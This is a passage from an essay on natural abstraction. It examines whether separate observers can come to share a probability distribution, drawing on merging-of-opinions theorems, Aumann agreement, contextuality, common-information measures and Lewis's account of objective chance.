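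Weak merging is nearly enough for natural abstraction. Agreement on Observables concerns only a limited set of observations, and weak merging eventually brings two people's probabilities for those observations within any given tolerance. The probabilities usually aren't exactly equal at any finite time, and whether near-equality is enough for the two people to share latents is a separate question.

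### Opinions that never merge

The theorem requires absolute continuity, unlimited time and a single stream of evidence that both people see. Observers in different places rarely see the same stream, and their opinions can fail to merge even when they do.

The simplest failure comes from dogmatic priors. If one person is certain that the coin's bias is 0.30 and another that it is 0.75, their forecasts for the next flip will always differ by 0.45. The failure is subtler with the bags of coins that Alice and Bob originally believed in. Both gave every finite sequence of flips a positive probability, but Alice ruled out every long-run frequency that Bob allowed. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient.

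The condition can also hold in one direction only. Suppose Frank gives a probability of one half each to the views of Carol, who has a uniform prior over the bias, and Erin, who is sure that the coin will alternate. Carol is certain that the coin will eventually show the same face twice in a row. When it does, Frank will drop Erin's view and agree with Carol exactly. But Frank thinks there is a 50% chance that the coin will alternate forever. After ten alternating flips, he would be 99.9% sure of the pattern, while Carol would still give the next head a probability of one half. Nielsen and Stewart proved in general that if one person's opinions are not absolutely continuous with respect to another's, the first person must give positive probability to polarization, in which shared evidence drives the distance between their opinions towards 1.

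An embedded observer cannot avoid this risk by having a prior that rules nothing out. Hilary Putnam (1963) showed that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Each bit of that sequence is the one the prior makes less likely, given the bits before it. No bit has more than a one-half chance, so the probability of the whole infinite sequence is zero. An observer made of ordinary matter presumably has to use probabilities it can compute, so it must exclude some computable worlds. Two such observers may exclude different ones, and then the convergence theorem does not guarantee that they will agree.

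The truth may also lie outside both people's models, a case Robert Berk studied in 1966. A Bayesian's opinions then concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. Suppose the coin's real bias is 0.6. Alice, with her original bag of 90% and 10% coins, becomes certain of the 90% coin, because its KL divergence from the truth is 0.45 bits and the 10% coin's is 1.08. Bob, with his original bag, becomes certain that the coin is fair.

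If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, opinions may never settle. When the coin is in fact fair, Alice's odds on the heads-heavy coin are 9 raised to the power of heads minus tails. After a thousand flips, heads and tails typically differ by about 25, so she is almost certain of one kind of coin. But heads and tails tie infinitely often, and each time she is back at 50%. Someone who believed in the same two coins but began 80% confident in the heads-heavy one is then back at 80%, so they disagree about the next flip as much as they did about the first. This doesn't contradict the theorem, even though their priors satisfy absolute continuity in both directions, because both of them gave a long-run frequency of one half a probability of zero. Embedded observers' models usually leave out the truth, so this is a serious limitation for them.

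### Agreeing about the data and disagreeing about the facts

Even people whose predictions merge may disagree about what the observations mean. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two people who watch a stream of signals to learn which of two states the world is in. In the standard model, both people know how often each signal occurs in each state. The economists ask what happens if the two people are slightly unsure of these frequencies.

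Here is a simple case of their argument. A detector near a factory gives a reading every minute. Alice expects alarms on 70% of readings if the factory is leaking and on 30% if it isn't, while Bob expects 71% and 29%. In either case, both are 99.9% sure that their figure is within 0.1 percentage points of the true frequency, and they spread the remaining 0.1% evenly over all possible frequencies. Both initially give a leak a 50% chance.

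If the alarm sounds on 70% of readings, then after 10,000 readings both are more than 99.9% sure of a leak. After 100,000 readings Alice is still sure, but Bob is back at 50%. By then he can tell that the frequency isn't 71%, so neither of his main expectations was right. That leaves the other frequencies he had allowed for, which he considers equally likely with or without a leak. They agree that 70% of future readings will be alarms but will never agree about the leak. Giving those other frequencies a smaller initial probability only delays the disagreement, as long as that probability isn't zero. Before the readings began, each was almost certain of learning the truth and almost certain that the other would not.

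Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every standard model is fragile in this sense, because some vanishingly small uncertainty about the signals produces lasting disagreement, and that the two people can agree closely for a long time before their opinions diverge. Not every small uncertainty has this effect. In one canonical family of examples, agreement is fragile if the distribution representing uncertainty about the signals has thick tails, like a Pareto distribution, and robust if it has thin tails, like a normal distribution.

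More alarms could leave someone less sure of a leak. Similarly, radioactive residue at three sites in a country would suggest a secret weapons programme, but residue in every building would suggest a faulty detector. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) draws a similar lesson from research on single pieces of public evidence. Such evidence cannot move Bayesians' opinions further apart when they are uncertain only about one quantity with finitely many values. Their opinions can diverge only if they are also uncertain about something else, such as the reliability of the source.

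This result is less damaging to natural abstraction than it first seems. The long-run frequency of alarms, like that of heads, is a natural latent for both Alice and Bob. The leak isn't, because no number of readings can show whether there is a leak, so the theory doesn't predict that they will agree about it. But people have a concept of a leak and care much more about leaks than about alarm frequencies. Alice and Bob could resolve their disagreement by finding other evidence, such as by inspecting the pipes, which is probably how most such disputes end in practice.

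### Belot's charge of arrogance

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives agreement with Q-probability 1, where Q is one of the people's own opinions. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot says he thinks Bayesians have made too much of such results. His main target is a related theorem, that a Bayesian is certain of converging to the truth. He points out that someone who begins certain that the coin's bias is one third is also certain of reaching the truth, though he will be wrong for almost every bias the coin could have.

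For coins this problem is easy to fix. David Freedman proved in 1963 that when a process has finitely many possible outcomes, updating a prior leads to the true hypothesis if the prior gives some probability to every region around that hypothesis, however small. A uniform prior over a coin's bias therefore succeeds whatever the bias is. With infinitely many possible outcomes, however, typical priors are essentially guaranteed to fail for typical hypotheses.

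Belot, in *Objectivity and Bias*, gives a harder problem using only zeros and ones. An agent sees an endless sequence one bit at a time and has to judge whether zeros and ones will be equally frequent in the long run. The agent is open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some further run of bits would change its mind. Someone who controls the sequence can supply that run, then another that changes its mind back, and so on forever. Belot proves that sequences which defeat an open-minded agent this way are typical, in a topological sense. But every Bayesian agent must give them a total probability of zero. He concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance.

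Cisewski, Kadane and other statisticians replied in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's topological standard defeats itself, because anyone who met it would need extreme prior opinions about long-run frequencies. They proposed that opinions are modest if they respond to new facts in a way that resolves disputes, and they used the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to make this precise.

Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, argue that this reply attributes stronger conditions to Belot than he endorses. They compare a better version of his argument to de Finetti's case against countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. The rule forbids treating infinitely many lottery tickets as equally likely, and de Finetti thought that rationality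 should permit this. Similarly, one can object to a theory that forbids people to doubt their own success without claiming that everyone ought to doubt it.

Adam Elga showed that Bayesians who give up countable additivity may have such doubts, and Brian Weatherson reached a similar result for agents who use a set of probability distributions instead of one. Belot finds this encouraging but incomplete, because a theory of rationality needs opinions that work for all questions at once.

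Belot's notion of a typical sequence is debatable. Nobody has shown that the world resembles a sequence built to defeat one particular observer, and the success of ordinary learning suggests that it doesn't. But his argument does clarify that the theorem establishes only each mind's certainty that different minds will agree, whereas natural abstraction requires that they actually do. A defender must also assume that the actual course of events falls outside the set of exceptions to which these minds give probability zero, and the theorem cannot establish that assumption about the world.

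### Aumann's theorem and the common prior

Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors and the same evidence. Robert Aumann (1976) proved that people with the same prior must assign an event the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge, even when their evidence differs. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

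For example, a dealer draws one of four coins, numbered 1 to 4, and Alice and Bob think each is equally likely. Coins 1 and 4 are silver. The dealer privately tells Alice whether the number is in the lower pair or the upper pair, and privately tells Bob whether it is 4. Both know what kind of hint the other receives. Suppose the coin is 1. Alice knows that it is 1 or 2, so she gives silver a probability of 1/2. Bob knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he gives it 1/3.

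They now announce their probabilities in turn. Bob learns nothing from Alice's 1/2, because she would have said the same if her hint had been the upper pair. Alice learns from Bob's 1/3 that the coin isn't 4. If her hint had been the upper pair, she would now know that the coin was 3 and say 0. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Bob can infer that the coin is 1 or 2, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

The proof is short. If both probabilities are common knowledge, there is a set of possibilities that Alice and Bob both publicly know to contain the truth. Alice would have had the same probability whichever of her possible hints within that set she had received, so her probability equals the probability of the event given the whole set. The same is true of Bob. Since they share a prior, their probabilities are equal.

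The conclusion fails without the common prior. If Bob had begun by thinking coin 1 twice as likely as each of the others, the same conversation would end with Alice at 1/2 and Bob at 2/3. Each would fully understand how the other reached their probability, and neither would have a reason to change their own.

Economists disagree about whether to assume a common prior. Aumann defended the assumption, while Faruk Gul (1998), cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, questioned whether it makes sense when there was no stage before the agents received their private information. The dealer's game has such a stage, just before the draw, but embedded observers do not, because there was never a time when two of them had no information and compared priors. Economists usually justify the assumption on the grounds that people have learned from a long shared history, but this justification depends on convergence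 theorems and all their conditions. The objection is that there is no common prior, so Aumann's theorem, which assumes one, does not answer it.

Vague evidence can make people disagree even if they share a prior. In *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), two policymakers start from the same probabilities for three outcomes. A scientific panel then reports that the true distribution is one of two candidates. Each policymaker adopts the candidate closer to the shared prior, but one measures closeness by KL divergence and the other by a different formula, so they choose different candidates. If the panel had instead ruled out one of the outcomes, the policymakers would have agreed.

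### Müller's observers without a world

The physicist Markus Müller goes further than the objection in *Law without law* (2017), where he does not assume that observers share a world at all. He describes an observer at any moment by a string of zeros and ones that records everything in its memory and senses, and postulates that this string alone determines the chances of what the observer experiences next.

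The chances come from algorithmic probability. A string's algorithmic probability is roughly the chance that a universal computer fed random bits will produce output beginning with that string, so strings that short programs can produce are more probable. Müller insists that these chances are not beliefs. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is too simple to believe anything.

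He then proves that the appearance of a lawful world can emerge. For any law μ that a computer can calculate, an observer's chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. This favours simple laws, so Alice may find that she can predict her experiences by imagining herself as a small part of a simple external process, which she will call the world.

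Suppose Alice meets Bob in her world. Her world's laws give probabilities for what the Bob she sees will experience next, but Bob's own probabilities depend only on his own string, and nothing so far guarantees that the two match. Alice might be nearly certain to see Bob watch the sunrise while Bob himself is likely to experience something else. By Müller's theorem on the emergence of objective reality, if Bob's record in Alice's world keeps growing one bit at a time and he never forgets anything, then with probability 1 under her world's laws, the difference between the two sets of probabilities tends to zero.

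The mathematics is close to that of merging opinions. Algorithmic probability gives every string at least 2^−K times the probability that a computable law gives it, so it cannot rule out anything the law allows. So if a 1,000-bit program can compute what Alice's world predicts for Bob, the total mismatch over his life is at most 1,000 bits of KL divergence. Müller stresses that the interpretation differs, because Bayesian merging concerns the beliefs of people who are already in one world.

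The theorem's conditions do not always hold. If Bob's record is much simpler than the laws of Alice's world together with a description of where to find him in it, his own chances will generally differ from those she sees. Müller calls such a Bob a probabilistic zombie, and argues for this difference informally without proving it. When the record is short, a program that reproduces it and then continues arbitrarily can be simpler than the true laws and so have more weight.

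The other failure occurs at death. Suppose a meteorite has a 99% chance of killing Bob in Alice's world. Müller's postulates require that Bob always pass into some next state, so the 99% has no meaning for him. If his chance of survival in Alice's world is small enough, her world no longer determines what he experiences. Müller calls this subjective immortality. He warns that the details may be an artefact of his postulates, which do not yet allow an observer to forget.

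If the theory is right, observers with no common world can still come to see nearly the same one, provided they live long enough and remember enough. But its central postulate is speculative and assumes more agreement than it first appears to. Alice and Bob have different strings, but the same rule turns each string into chances. If Bob's chances followed a different rule, one that ruled out the laws of Alice's world, the proof would fail and nothing would make his experiences agree with what she sees.

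## Observers who see different parts of the world, from 1962

The convergence theorems apply to observers who see the same evidence. When observers see different variables, whether they can share a distribution depends on how their sets of variables overlap.

The views often fit together easily. Suppose the dealer's heads-heavy coins land heads 90% of the time and are slightly overweight, while his tails-heavy coins land heads 10% of the time and are slightly underweight. He picks a kind at random. Alice sees one flip, while Bob, in the next room, only weighs the coin.

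| | Heads | Tails | Bob's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy coin | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Light coin | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Alice's distribution | 0.50 | 0.50 | |

Alice and Bob have distributions over different variables, but the distributions don't conflict, because each is a marginal of the same table. Anyone who saw both the flip and the scales could learn the whole table. If every case were like this, different marginals would be no objection to a shared distribution.

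### What separate records leave open

Alice and Bob can't reconstruct the table from their separate records. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin and Bob sees another. The coins may be independent, or a hidden mechanism may make them always land the same way up. In either case, Alice sees heads half the time, and so does Bob. Their separate records are consistent with any probability from 0 to 0.5 that both coins land heads.

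A coupling is any joint distribution that fits a given pair of marginals. In their survey *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, Yu and Tan (2022) state that the smallest possible chance of a mismatch between the two variables, across all couplings, is the total variation distance between the marginals. If Alice's coin lands heads 60% of the time and Bob's 50%, the two must differ at least 10% of the time. They could also differ as much as 90% of the time, so Alice and Bob can learn very little from the marginals about how often their coins differ.

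Watching for longer doesn't help. Suppose Alice begins 90% sure that the two fair coins are linked, and Bob only 10% sure. Any sequence either of them sees is equally probable whether or not there is a link, so after a million flips Alice is still 90% sure and Bob is still 10% sure. But if they compare records and find ten matches in a row, which independent coins would produce once in 1,024 tries, Bob's probability of a link rises from 10% to about 99%.

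The relationship between the coins matters because latents depend on the joint distribution. If the coins always match, the face they show is an exact natural latent carrying 1 bit of information. If they are independent, a latent has nothing to explain, so the only exact natural latent is a constant. Two agents could therefore agree perfectly about each coin and still violate Wentworth and Lorell's Agreement on Observables condition, which applies to the joint distribution. Each agent needs a model of both coins, and an agent who has seen only one must rely on its prior for how they are related.

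People who see different parts of the world often fill the gap by talking or by walking into the next room. But natural abstraction is also supposed to cover minds that have never communicated, and for them the gap remains. Two such minds could each learn everything they can from their own side and still disagree about whether there is anything to share.

### Three coins that can't all be opposite

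Sometimes no joint distribution fits what every observer sees. Three coins lie under three cups. Alice looks at coins 1 and 2 in some rounds, Bob at coins 2 and 3 in others, and Carol at coins 1 and 3 in the rest. Each of them always finds one head and one tail, and each coin of the pair is equally likely to be the head. They agree that every coin shows heads half the time. But if coin 1 shows heads, coin 2 must show tails, so coin 3 must show heads, and Carol's two coins match. No assignment of probabilities to the eight arrangements of three coins therefore fits all three reports.

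Anupam Garg and David Mermin gave this example with variables worth 1 or −1, and Svozil (2017), in *Classical versus quantum probabilities & correlations*, connects it to a much older idea. The logician George Boole had observed that the probabilities of related events must satisfy certain inequalities, which he called "conditions of possible experience". Three coins have only two faces to show, so in any arrangement at least one pair matches, and therefore

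P(1 ≠ 2) + P(2 ≠ 3) + P(1 ≠ 3) ≤ 2.

The three reports add up to 3. They would still be impossible together if each pair differed only 70% of the time.

The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev worked out when this can happen, in connection with the theory of games between coalitions. In *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions* (Vorob'ev, 1962), he started with groups of variables that someone observes together. He called the distributions for these groups consistent if they agree wherever the groups overlap. He asked which patterns of groups guarantee that consistent distributions can come from a single joint distribution, whatever the probabilities are.

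*On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (Soares Barbosa, 2014) gives a simplified version of the answer, which amounts to repeating two steps. The first ignores any group that lies inside a larger one, and the second deletes the variables that belong to only one group. If this eventually removes every variable, any consistent set of distributions over the groups must have a joint distribution. If some variables can't be removed, at least one consistent set has no joint distribution.

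Suppose only Alice and Bob look under the cups. Coin 1 belongs only to Alice's group and coin 3 only to Bob's, so both can go, and coin 2 follows. A joint must exist, and *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), a review of related problems in physics, constructs one by gluing the two distributions at the variable they share:

P(x1, x2, x3) = P(x1, x2) P(x2, x3) / P(x2).

For the opposite coins, this assigns probability one half each to heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-tails. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) proves a general version by adding variables one at a time. Once Carol joins, every coin belongs to two groups, so the procedure can't start.

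Letting observers see more at once does not always give them a shared distribution. Suppose there are four coins, observers look at three at a time, and every group of three always shows either no heads or two, with the four possible arrangements equally common. Any two coins then look independent. But coins 1 and 2 determine coin 3 for one observer and coin 4 for another, by the same rule, so in a shared distribution coins 3 and 4 would always match, and they could not be independent. According to *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026), patterns of this type, in which observers see every group except the full set, were pivotal in Vorob'ev's proof.

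Even when a joint distribution must exist, it may not be unique. The gluing formula makes coins 1 and 3 independent once coin 2 is known, but in general other joint distributions that link coins 1 and 3 directly would fit the reports equally well. Passing Vorob'ev's test therefore doesn't give Alice and Bob, with their two separate coins, a unique joint distribution.

Reports that fit no joint distribution are more informative than reports that fit one. If the coins under the cups have definite faces in every round, a ledger of all three faces in each round would give a joint distribution. If looking changes nothing, and each observer's rounds are a fair sample of all the rounds, the three reports must match the ledger. If the reports fit no joint distribution, the observers must therefore have looked under different conditions. Perhaps the dealer watches who is coming and arranges the coins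 accordingly.

The same thing can happen in more ordinary settings. Suppose three clinics each treat a different pair of three illnesses. People with neither of a clinic's illnesses stay at home and people with both go to hospital, so each clinic sees only patients with exactly one. The doctors at every clinic find that their two illnesses never occur together. Like the three reports about the coins, the clinics' records cannot be combined, because the clinics have different patients.

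In both stories, a joint distribution exists once the model includes a variable for who is looking. "Coin 1 as Alice finds it" and "coin 1 as Carol finds it" were two variables with one name. So the three-coin example rules out a shared distribution that leaves the observers out, but not necessarily one that includes them. Quantum measurements that nobody can perform together can also lack a joint distribution, as *Memory cost of quantum contextuality with Pauli observables* (2025) explains, though Soares Barbosa shows that averages over enough particles do have one. For everyday objects the threat seems small, because one person can usually observe all the parts together.

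### What two views have in common

Now suppose a joint distribution exists and Alice and Bob both know it, but they see different parts of the world. What do their views have in common? Yu and Tan give the example of two sets of pictures, one of aeroplanes against a blue sky and the other of unicorns against a blue sky. Intuitively, the two sets have the sky in common, and the amount they have in common is the number of bits needed to describe it. Information theorists have defined this precisely in more than one way, and these definitions usually give different answers.

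The strictest answer counts only what both observers can work out with certainty. Péter Gács and János Körner published it in *Problems of Control and Information Theory* (1973), under the title *Common information is far less than mutual information*. If Alice sees X and Bob sees Y, their Gács–Körner common information is

max H(f(X)), over all functions f and g such that f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1.

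Here H is entropy. In the language of natural latents, this is the entropy of the most informative exact redund.

One can find this redund by drawing a dot for each thing Alice might see and a dot for each thing Bob might see, then joining one of Alice's dots to one of Bob's whenever the two observations can occur together. f and g must give joined dots the same value, so all the dots in a connected cluster share one value. The shared variable is therefore the label of the cluster containing Alice's and Bob's observations. If the dealer tells both Alice and Bob whether a coin is silver or copper, and privately tells each something unrelated, there are two clusters, silver and copper. In the example of the flip and the weight, all four combinations are possible, so there is one cluster and the common information is zero.

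Gács and Körner proved that Alice and Bob can't extract matching bits at a higher rate by saving up a long series of independent draws, even if they accept a small chance of a mismatch. But the clusters depend only on which combinations are possible, so any change of prior that keeps the same set of possible combinations also keeps the same clusters.

Mutual information gives a middle answer, 0.531 bits for the flip and the weight. But this is an amount of information, and there may be no variable that both Alice and Bob could identify as containing it.

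Aaron Wyner (1975) asked what it would take to explain the connection completely. Wyner common information is

min I(X, Y; W), over all variables W that make X and Y independent once W is known.

Wyner common information measures how much information the simplest exact mediator carries about the two views. Suppose the dealer wants machines in two separate rooms to imitate a long series of flips and weighings. He may send both machines the same message, and each may add its own randomness. Wyner showed that the common information is also the length of the shortest message that works, in bits per pair.

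The dealer can use less than the 1 bit needed to send the kind of coin. He sends a random bit, and each machine copies it with a 5.3% chance of error. The copies disagree when exactly one machine errs, which happens 2 × 0.053 × 0.947, or 10%, of the time, as required. Wyner proved that the smallest possible message is 0.873 bits. In general, if two fair bits disagree with probability p, the minimum is 1 + h(p) − 2h(a), where a = (1 − √(1 − 2p))/2 and h is the entropy of a biased coin.

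Gács–Körner common information is never greater than mutual information, which is never greater than Wyner common information. If Alice and Bob can both compute some variable U, then the mutual information between their views is at least H(U), the entropy of U. If W is an exact mediator, then everything Alice's view reveals about Bob's passes through W, so W must carry at least as much information as the two views share.

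The table gives the values, in bits, when Alice and Bob each see a fair coin and Bob's result depends on hers in different ways.

| Bob's result | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same as Alice's | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but a fresh flip replaces it 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| The same, but a fresh flip replaces it 10% of the time | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
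| The opposite of Alice's 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Independent of Alice's | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One per cent of noise reduces the extractable information from 1 bit to zero, even though Alice and Bob still see the same face 99.5% of the time. Wyner's measure hardly changes. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states more generally that Wyner common information changes continuously with the distribution, while Gács–Körner common information does not.

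### Why exact natural latents are so rare

An exact natural latent must be both a redund and a mediator. A redund can't have more entropy than the Gács–Körner common information, and a mediator must carry at least the Wyner common information. Mutual information is always at least the Gács–Körner quantity and at most the Wyner quantity, so a latent can meet both conditions only if all three are equal. Conversely, if all three are equal, the cluster label is an exact natural latent.

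This happens only in the first and last rows of the table, and in the last row the latent is a constant. Most measurement error can turn any observation into any other, and noise of that kind joins all the clusters into one. So if Alice and Bob look at a room through ordinary cameras, there is probably no informative feature that each could compute from their own pictures and be certain that their results would match.

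Csirmaz (2023) makes the point in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, using three quantities that match the errors of a natural latent. For any variable Z, they are the information Alice's view adds about Z once Bob's is known, the information Bob's view adds once Alice's is known, and the dependence between the views that remains once Z is known. The first two are redundancy errors and the third is the mediation error. (Wentworth and Lorell's theorem measured redundancy error by the entropy left in the latent once one view is known. The two measures agree whenever the views together determine the latent.) All three quantities can be zero only if the views are independent within each cluster.

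Part of the proof can be shown on a grid, with Alice's observations as rows, Bob's as columns, and a cell for each pair that can occur together. If Bob's view adds nothing about Z once Alice's is known, then Z has the same distribution in every cell of a row. If Alice's adds nothing once Bob's is known, the same is true of every column. If you can also get from any cell to any other by moving along rows and columns, Z has the same distribution in every cell, so it carries no information about either view.

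Csirmaz also shows that if the condition fails, the three errors can't all come arbitrarily close to zero at once. Each pair of views that lacks an exact natural latent has its own positive minimum error across all choices of concept.

### The price of an approximate one

How large is that minimum? *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, starts from an identity that holds for every latent Λ and every pair of views:

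the sum of the two redundancy errors = I(Λ; X, Y) − I(X; Y) + the mediation error.

If a latent has no mediation error, it accounts for all the dependence between two variables, so it carries at least their Wyner common information. Its redundancy errors must therefore add up to at least their Wyner common information minus their mutual information. For the flip and the weight, that is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits.

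The post then solves the case where the two views are numbers with a joint normal distribution. Suppose Alice and Bob weigh the same coin on separate scales. The coins' true weights vary with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and each scale has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a gram. The two readings then have a correlation of 0.8 and share 0.737 bits. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives a formula for the information in the simplest complete explanation, which here is ½ log₂(1.8/0.2), or 1.585 bits. The true weight is such an explanation. It carries 0.848 bits more than the readings share. Once Alice has her own reading, Bob's would add half of that excess, 0.424 bits, to her knowledge of the weight.

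Better scales make this leftover larger, and it approaches half a bit per view as the errors shrink. A second reading from an equally good scale roughly halves the variance of Alice's estimate, and halving a variance always provides half a bit of information. Only perfect scales, which make the second reading redundant, bring the leftover from near half a bit to zero. If the scales are accurate to a thousandth of a gram, the half bit concerns thousandths of a gram. As the scales improve further, it concerns decimal places too small to matter, while the information that the readings share grows without limit.

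Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips behave in the same way. They share about 3.9 bits, all explained by the coin's bias, and the second batch adds half a bit about the bias to what the first reveals. Longer batches don't remove this half bit, although each half of an endless series reveals the long-run frequency exactly. By contrast, one batch nearly always reveals the median that Carol recorded, but the median is a yes-or-no variable, so it can account for at most 1 of the 3.9 bits.

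For normal distributions, the post gives the full range of trade-offs, using a result by the information theorists Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar. With the half-gram scales, a latent that leaves 0.05 bits of the connection unexplained can have redundancy errors of 0.258 bits instead of 0.424. The smallest achievable value for the largest of the three errors is 0.159 bits, and it rises towards 0.208 as the correlation approaches 1. The trade-off is much worse for views that overlap weakly. At a correlation of 0.5 they share only 0.208 bits, and explaining all of it leaves a redundancy error of 0.292 bits per view.

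*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept, and that an AI's version will always differ somewhat from a human's. This seems too strong, because Alice and Bob can both have the concept of a coin's true weight while being unsure of its value, as they can with a long-run frequency. The redundancy errors do weaken the guarantee that any other mediator will determine the weight. For example, Bob's own reading is a mediator, but it doesn't determine the true weight.

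Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is supposed to hold whatever mediator the other mind uses, even if that mind uses its own reading as the latent, which few people would do. For observers with noisy, partial views, the theorem's guarantee holds only to within an error whose size depends on how much their views overlap.

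## Objective chance as a reply, from 1980

The convergence theorems require a common stream of evidence, which observers in different places often lack. Another reply to the objection is that the shared distribution belongs to the world. If a coin has a real chance of landing heads, Alice and Bob can both try to learn that chance, whatever they believed at first and whichever flips they see.

### The Principal Principle

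The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), agreed with de Finetti that some probabilities are degrees of belief, which he called credences, but thought science also needs objective chances. He began with a questionnaire about a coin that you are sure has a 50% chance of landing heads when tossed at noon. Your credence in heads should be 50%. If you then learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but remain sure of the chance, your credence should still be 50%, because earlier tosses matter only as evidence about the chance. If a reliable witness tells you in the afternoon that the coin landed heads, your credence should then be close to 100%, although the chance just before noon was 50%.

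Lewis's Principal Principle generalises these answers. Let C be any reasonable initial credence function, meaning the probabilities that a reasonable person might have before any evidence. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and let E be any other information that is compatible with X and admissible at t. Then

C(A | X and E) = x.

Information is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. Lewis offered no full definition, but he argued that facts about history up to time t are generally admissible, and so are facts about how chances depend on history. The witness's report is inadmissible at noon. Some statements about later chances are inadmissible too. If you enter a labyrinth at 11:00 and choose your turns by tossing a coin, you may have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. If you learned at 11:00 that your chance would fall to 26% by 11:30,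 you could infer that your first turns would go badly.

Someone who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by their credence in it. In Lewis's example, you are 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%, so your credence in heads should be 62%. De Finetti's theorem expresses exchangeable opinions as the same kind of average, but for Lewis the unknown number is a property of the coin and its surroundings.

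### A common target for different priors

Suppose Alice and Bob both think that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.6. Alice gives 0.6 a prior of 50%, and Bob gives it 1%. Under the Principal Principle, both must assign the same probability to any sequence of flips given each hypothesis, so the same evidence multiplies their odds of 0.6 against 0.5 by the same factor. For 60 heads in 100 flips, the factor is about 7.5, which takes Alice to 88% and Bob to 7%. For 600 heads in 1,000 flips, it is over 500 million, and both become practically certain of 0.6.

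Alice and Bob don't even need to watch the same flips. If the chance of heads is 0.6 and each of them sees a different thousand flips, their frequencies of heads will typically differ by only about 0.02. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't cover this case, because they have no evidence in common.

Lewis also required that a reasonable initial credence function never rule out a possibility completely. This would forbid Alice's and Bob's initial beliefs about the bags of coins, but the requirement is hard for an embedded observer to meet, since Putnam showed that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

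Two people who accept the principle have the same target, the objective chance, and can still violate Agreement on Observables at every finite time. The principle fixes the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis about the chance, but, as Lewis said, the prior over those hypotheses depends on a person's initial credences and earlier evidence. People also can't always reach the target. There may be an objective chance that two coins in separate rooms land the same way up, but someone who sees only one of the coins will never learn it.

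### Chances as a summary of everything that happens

Lewis wanted to believe that all facts, including the fact that a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, are particular facts, such as how each coin landed, or combinations of them. In 1980 he considered and rejected the idea that the true theory of chance is the one that best fits the whole pattern of events. By 1994 he had found a way to defend a version of this idea, now called the best-system account.

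Rival systems of laws can summarise a complete record of everything that ever happens. A good system is simple, informative and fits the record well, meaning that it gives a high probability to what actually happened. A list of a million patternless coin flips is informative but very long, while the statement that each flip has an even chance of heads is short and fits well. If the statement belongs to the system with the best overall balance of simplicity, informativeness and fit, this alone makes the chance of heads one half.

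*Best System Approaches to Chance* (Schwarz, 2014) describes chance on this view as "a kind of statistical summary of actual outcomes". This deals with the problem of the God who sets a coin's chance with a dial and then chooses each flip separately. The flips are evidence about the chance because they help to determine it.

Lewis's original worry was that such chances undermine themselves. If a world contains only ten coin flips, five of them heads, and its best system gives each flip a chance of one half of landing heads, then the chance of ten heads is 1/1,024. But if all ten flips had landed heads, the best system would have given heads a different chance. Someone who is certain that the chance is one half should therefore be certain that ten heads will not occur, while the Principal Principle requires a credence of 1/1,024 that they will.

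Lewis eventually solved the problem by matching credence to the chance conditional on the theory of chance being true. If an even chance just means that five of the ten flips land heads, the credence that the first two are heads should be 5/10 × 4/9, or 2/9, instead of 1/4. In a world with as many events as ours, the correction is usually negligible.

The appeal to simplicity is more troublesome for natural abstraction. A system's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it, so Lewis required a vocabulary that refers to natural properties. A theory that uses best-system chances to explain why some concepts are natural therefore assumes part of its conclusion. A defender can reply that Lewis's natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, so the theory still has to derive concepts such as trees and temperature. That seems fair, but the shared distribution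 is then a summary of the entire history of the universe, and every embedded observer has to estimate it from a tiny sample.

### A wheel that brings opinions together

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the state of the world before noon settles how the coin will land. Both the earlier history and the laws are admissible, so the Principal Principle allows only chances of 0 and 1. Jenann Ismael's *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009) names Karl Popper and Lewis among those who rejected objective probabilities in deterministic settings. Lewis thought that real coin tosses can still have chances between 0 and 1, because air resistance depends partly on chance events in chemical bonds. In *Deterministic Chance* (2010), Glynn disagrees with Lewis about deterministic worlds. He argues that sciences other than fundamental physics have probabilistic laws even there, and that the probabilities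 in those laws do everything a chance should do.

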